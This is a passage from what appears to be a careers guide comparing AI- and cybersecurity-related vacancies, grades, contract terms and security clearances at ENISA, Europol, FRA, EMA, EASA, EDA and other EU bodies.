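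The framework's planned update with AI skills has no date yet, but at the end of 2025 ENISA began preparing to make AI a separate core competence for its own staff, with training at five levels. Candidates must already show a set level in each of the five existing competences, so later notices may well require a set level in AI too. It would help anyone who has tested an AI system for weaknesses, or written rules for its safe use in a security team, to keep a record of what they did and the results.

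Joining one of ENISA's working groups for outside experts is a way to get to know the agency before applying for a job. ENISA publishes calls for experts to help draft certification schemes, and in 2025 it had 25 outside experts working on digital identity wallets and 30 on managed security services. Its Advisory Group, which comments on the agency's work as a whole, is harder to join. ENISA chose 26 members from 300 eligible applications in 2025, though this rate is a poor guide to competition for jobs. The group's opinion papers that year included one on cybersecurity in AI. Working group members get no formal advantage in a selection, but their work gives them the kind of specific evidence that the board scores.

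Working at a national cybersecurity authority is a slower route to ENISA but may be better preparation. ENISA consults these authorities constantly, and their staff can apply for secondment. The agency budgeted for 15 seconded experts in 2025 but had 12 at the end of the year, so it seems to have some unfilled places. EU Training's *Seconded National Experts* listing shows an ENISA call for Athens that is open until 31 December 2026. Other agencies also use secondment for AI work. FRA's *Seconded National Expert* (2026) notice, from the EU's fundamental rights agency in Vienna, offered a one-year post on data, AI and digitalisation.

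Anyone interested in a secondment should talk to their employer first, because it has to release them and keep paying their salary. They should also agree with the employer on what job they will return to. A secondment doesn't turn into an ENISA contract, so an expert who wants to stay has to apply through a selection like everyone else.

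## AI-related jobs at other EU agencies

In 2025 and 2026, Europol, the border agency Frontex and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency each advertised a job with AI in its title. ENISA's recent notices for cybersecurity staff did not have AI in their titles. The Fundamental Rights Agency wanted an analyst to study how AI affects people's rights, which is close to AI governance. Europol wanted an engineer to bring AI into police systems. Most other agencies look for expertise in medicines, aviation or defence, and AI may be part of the work. None of these jobs seems to be mainly about protecting AI models from attack, so ENISA is still the closest match among the agencies for that work. Most of the vacancies below have closed, but they show what each agency looks for.

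### Police and border systems

Europol, in The Hague, helps national police forces share and analyse information about serious crime and terrorism. A 2022 reform allowed it to process large and complex datasets, and most of its need for AI comes from this work.

Europol (2025) advertised for an AI architect at grade AD8, with applications due by 7 March 2025. If investigators wanted a model to sort through messages on seized phones, for example, the architect would choose the tools, define what data the model needs, fit it into Europol's existing systems and monitor its performance. The architect would also check that the model complies with the law, including on bias and privacy.

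Candidates needed a degree or equivalent training, plus nine years of work experience, and had to have led AI projects and put models into production. Legal and ethical compliance was one of nine specific duties, and policy experience was not among the criteria. The post is therefore mostly AI engineering, and a policy analyst would have had little chance. Europol's ICT department alone had over 150 internal staff at the time, more than all of ENISA, so an engineer would have many more technical colleagues there.

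Europol also hires at lower grades. Its *Specialist* notice of April 2026 advertised an AD6 post in advanced data analytics, and its *Senior Agent* notice (2026) advertised a contract agent post in data management. Europol marked the second post "Non-Restricted". It reserves some other posts for people from national police forces and similar authorities, so outsiders should look for this label first.

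There may soon be many more such jobs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 June, would make Europol a "technology and innovation hub" for national police forces. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that Europol would pool the development of AI tools for analysing unstructured data. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to double Europol's staff and has earmarked about €3 billion for the agency over the next budget period. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* summary puts the additional EU funding at about €1.05 billion. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the law, and the posts also depend on later budgets.

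The proposal is controversial because of how it would let Europol use personal data. Europol currently may not store such data without some indication that it is relevant. Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties, argues in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that Europol could in future collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it was useful. It also cites former Europol officials who told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" that avoided data protection requirements. The Commission responds that criminals already use AI and large amounts of data on a scale that no single country can match, and that the new powers would respect fundamental rights. An applicant who cares about this could ask at interview who checks a new AI tool before investigators use it.

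eu-LISA, which has its seat in Tallinn and its technical site in Strasbourg, describes its task in *Policy Officer* as designing, developing and operating large information systems for internal security, borders and justice. These include the databases of visas, border crossings and asylum seekers' fingerprints. In a February 2026 notice, eu-LISA (2026) named the AI Act among the laws that will require changes to its systems. The Act classes many uses of AI in migration and border control as high-risk, so the agency will need people who can turn its rules into technical requirements.

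eu-LISA does not appear to have advertised a job with AI in the title in 2025 or 2026. The closest is probably its *Senior Data Architect* (2026), an AD7 post in Strasbourg that closed in July. The architect helps the agency manage datasets that are growing in volume and complexity as it adds new systems. This is ordinary data engineering, although any AI that uses the data will depend on it. The agency's *Senior Information Technology Officer* (2026), also AD7, was a project management post.

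Applications for Frontex's *Data and Artificial Intelligence Technical Lead*, an AD8 post in Warsaw, closed in October 2025. Judging by the title, it is more like Europol's architect post than a policy job.

### Medicines, aviation and finance

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in Amsterdam, coordinates the authorisation and safety monitoring of medicines, as the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for the Executive Director of the European Medicines Agency (EMA)* (2026) explains. AI matters to the agency because drug companies use it and the agency's own assessors might use it too. EMA researchers surveyed 273 people about research priorities for AI in medicines regulation. The respondents' main concern, by a wide margin, was whether AI tools are accurate and reliable, according to Academic Jobs' *European Academics Contribute to EMA Paper on AI Priorities in Medicines Regulation*.

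The only recent EMA vacancy clearly about AI seems to be a traineeship, *Trainee (Shape the Future)*. It was open to students and recent graduates, with a start date of 1 October 2026. The trainee experiments with AI tools that might make clinical trial applications simpler and faster to assess. This is a good way to see how a regulator decides whether to trust an AI tool, but the position is temporary and entry-level.

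AI is at most a small part of the job in EMA's more senior posts. The June 2026 advert for the *SNE/Scientific Specialist*, a secondment, listed experience with data analytics that include AI alongside other items such as medicines assessment at a national authority. The *Regulatory & Scientific Digitalisation Project Management Specialist* was an AD6 post for a project manager with experience in business analytics, and paid €5,980 a month after tax. Someone who can test AI systems has a skill that EMA needs, but would probably also have to know something about medicines regulation.

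The aviation safety agency EASA, in Cologne, certifies aircraft and writes safety rules. The AI Act leaves AI in aircraft largely to aviation law, so EASA has a bigger role in setting the detailed requirements than most agencies have in their fields. EASA has about 900 staff and recruits software engineers as well as pilots, safety analysts and lawyers, according to the EU Jobs Aggregator. It doesn't seem to have advertised a post with AI in its title recently. Its *Cabin Safety Expert* post, at grade AD6, which closed in September 2026, is more typical. An engineer who has had flight software certified would have a much better chance than a generalist in AI safety, and would probably work on AI only when a product or rule involved it.

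The same is likely true of the EU's financial supervisors, which are the banking and securities markets authorities in Paris and the insurance authority in Frankfurt. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life and health insurance. A specialist in financial regulation could therefore do a good deal of AI governance without applying for an AI job.

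### Fundamental rights

The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), in Vienna, researches how well people's rights are respected in practice and advises EU institutions and governments. It has no power to enforce the AI Act, but the Act gives FRA and ENISA each a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. The Board is made up of national representatives and coordinates how countries apply the Act.

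FRA's *AI and Digital Rights Analyst* (2026), which closed on 31 August, was the closest of these vacancies to AI governance. The post was graded AD6, with the same basic salary as a new cybersecurity expert at ENISA. The analyst runs research on AI and online content, drafts legal and policy analysis, writes guidance for practitioners and contributes to FRA's work with the AI Board and the Advisory Forum.

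For example, a welfare office might use a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate. A FRA analyst could study whether the model picks out single mothers or migrants more often than others, and whether claimants can find out why the office chose them. The analyst might then turn the findings into a handbook for officials. An ENISA officer would be more interested in whether someone could tamper with the model.

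Candidates needed a degree followed by three years of relevant experience, including research on digital technology and fundamental rights. They had to know the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law. FRA also required at least one peer-reviewed publication "or equivalent", and it rejected anyone who scored zero on any essential criterion. A paper on AI governance could therefore decide an application to FRA, though it does little for one to ENISA. Most security engineers would not meet these requirements.

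Applications for FRA's secondment on data, AI and digitalisation closed on the same day. FRA had advertised a similar secondment in December 2024, so national officials who missed this round may well get another chance. The tasks in the 2024 secondment included helping to design research on AI.

### Research funding and defence

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre in Bucharest manages EU money for cybersecurity research and for putting the results into use. Its staff can influence which AI security projects get funding, but they don't usually do the research.

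The centre advertised for a chief cybersecurity and innovation officer at AD11 until 30 July 2026. The title suggests a senior management job in cybersecurity, with AI as one subject among several. The job site that carried *Chief Cybersecurity and Innovation Officer* (2026) wrongly named the Commission as the employer, and the centre's initials appear only in the reference number. The site's take-home pay estimate of about €7,300 a month is probably too low, because it used a coefficient of 64.5% for Bucharest, well below the current one. It is safer for applicants to check the official notice before relying on a listing like this.

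The European Defence Agency (EDA), in Brussels, helps governments develop and buy military equipment together. Its posts are mostly for people who already know defence. *Project Officer Cyber (Operations and operational validation)*, an AD8 notice that closed in July 2026, lists duties that include working out what cyber defence forces need, planning tests of new systems and chairing groups of national experts. Candidates needed six years of relevant experience and had to have worked on cyber programmes run by national or international agencies. The duties do not include AI. The notice's only mention of AI is a ban on using it to write applications, and EDA may reject any application written even partly with generative AI.

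EDA's *Project Officer for Experimentation* (also AD8, from autumn 2026) is closer to AI. The officer helps run trials of new technology, from simulations to field tests, and decide what to measure and what counts as evidence. Anyone who evaluates AI models would recognise most of this work. Experience with robotics or autonomous systems was an advantage, but a record in defence trials and international cooperation was essential, so a model evaluator from an AI company would probably not have been shortlisted.

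Two other EDA vacancies were closer to ordinary cybersecurity. The *Project Officer* notice for cyber defence technologies, at AD10, closed in April 2026. The *Information Security & Secure Communication Officer*, with a basic salary of €4,449, looks after the agency's own security policies and risk register. This second post required only three years of experience, so it could be a realistic first EU job for a security specialist who wants to move towards defence.

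### How the hiring rules differ from ENISA's

The table compares temporary-agent posts.

| Agency and post | First contract | Renewal | Security check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENISA | 4 years | Possible | SECRET clearance for some posts |
| Europol, AI architect | 4 years | Normally 2 more years, then indefinite | CONFIDENTIAL clearance |
| eu-LISA, data architect | 5 years | Possible | SECRET clearance |
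| FRA, AI analyst | 3 years | Possible | Proof of a clean criminal record |
| EDA, cyber project officer | 4 years | Once, for 4 more years | SECRET clearance |

Europol requires all its staff to hold security clearance at the level stated in the vacancy notice. New employees normally start work with a certificate of good conduct and must get the clearance before their nine-month probation ends, or Europol may end the contract. People who already hold a valid clearance at the right level don't need the certificate. All staff at the European Defence Agency (EDA) also need clearance, and candidates must be in a position to obtain it when they apply.

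For its AI architect post, Europol planned to invite only the eight highest-scoring applicants, plus any tied for eighth place, to a written test and interview. Its reserve list lasts 24 months, much less than ENISA's list for cybersecurity officers. Europol estimated that a single expatriate at AD8 would take home €8,593 a month at 2024 rates. The same grade pays less than that in Athens even before tax, though The Hague is more expensive. Both Europol and FRA accepted only EU nationals, so a Norwegian or Swiss candidate eligible at ENISA could not have applied.

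EDA has its own staff regulations, and the differences matter most to people who want a long career in the EU administration. An EDA contract lasts eight years at most. EDA staff can't use the mobility arrangements between agencies, whereas Europol may let a temporary agent from another agency carry over their contract terms. EDA's pension arrangements are also separate from the EU scheme. Staff who leave can, under certain conditions, transfer their contributions to another scheme or take them as a payment. This may suit an officer or engineer who plans to return to a defence ministry or company after a few years.

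### Bodies that applicants may mistake for agencies

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre are parts of the Commission and hire under its rules. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so it is an obvious place for a security engineer to apply. The Joint Research Centre recently sought a data engineer for AI on a three-year Commission contract, renewable up to a total of six years. CERT-EU is the shared cybersecurity service of all the EU institutions, bodies and agencies, and helps them prevent and respond to attacks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an independent authority that oversees how EU bodies, including Europol, handle personal data. Its *Data Scientist*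 vacancy, an AI post at grade AD5 that closed in March 2026, was for a permanent official, which is more secure than a typical agency contract. ENISA works with all four, but none of them is a decentralised agency, so applicants need to check each one's own vacancies. The European Central Bank also has an "AI Office", but that team promotes the responsible use of AI inside the bank and does not supervise AI companies, according to the ECB's *AI Adoption Lead* (2026).
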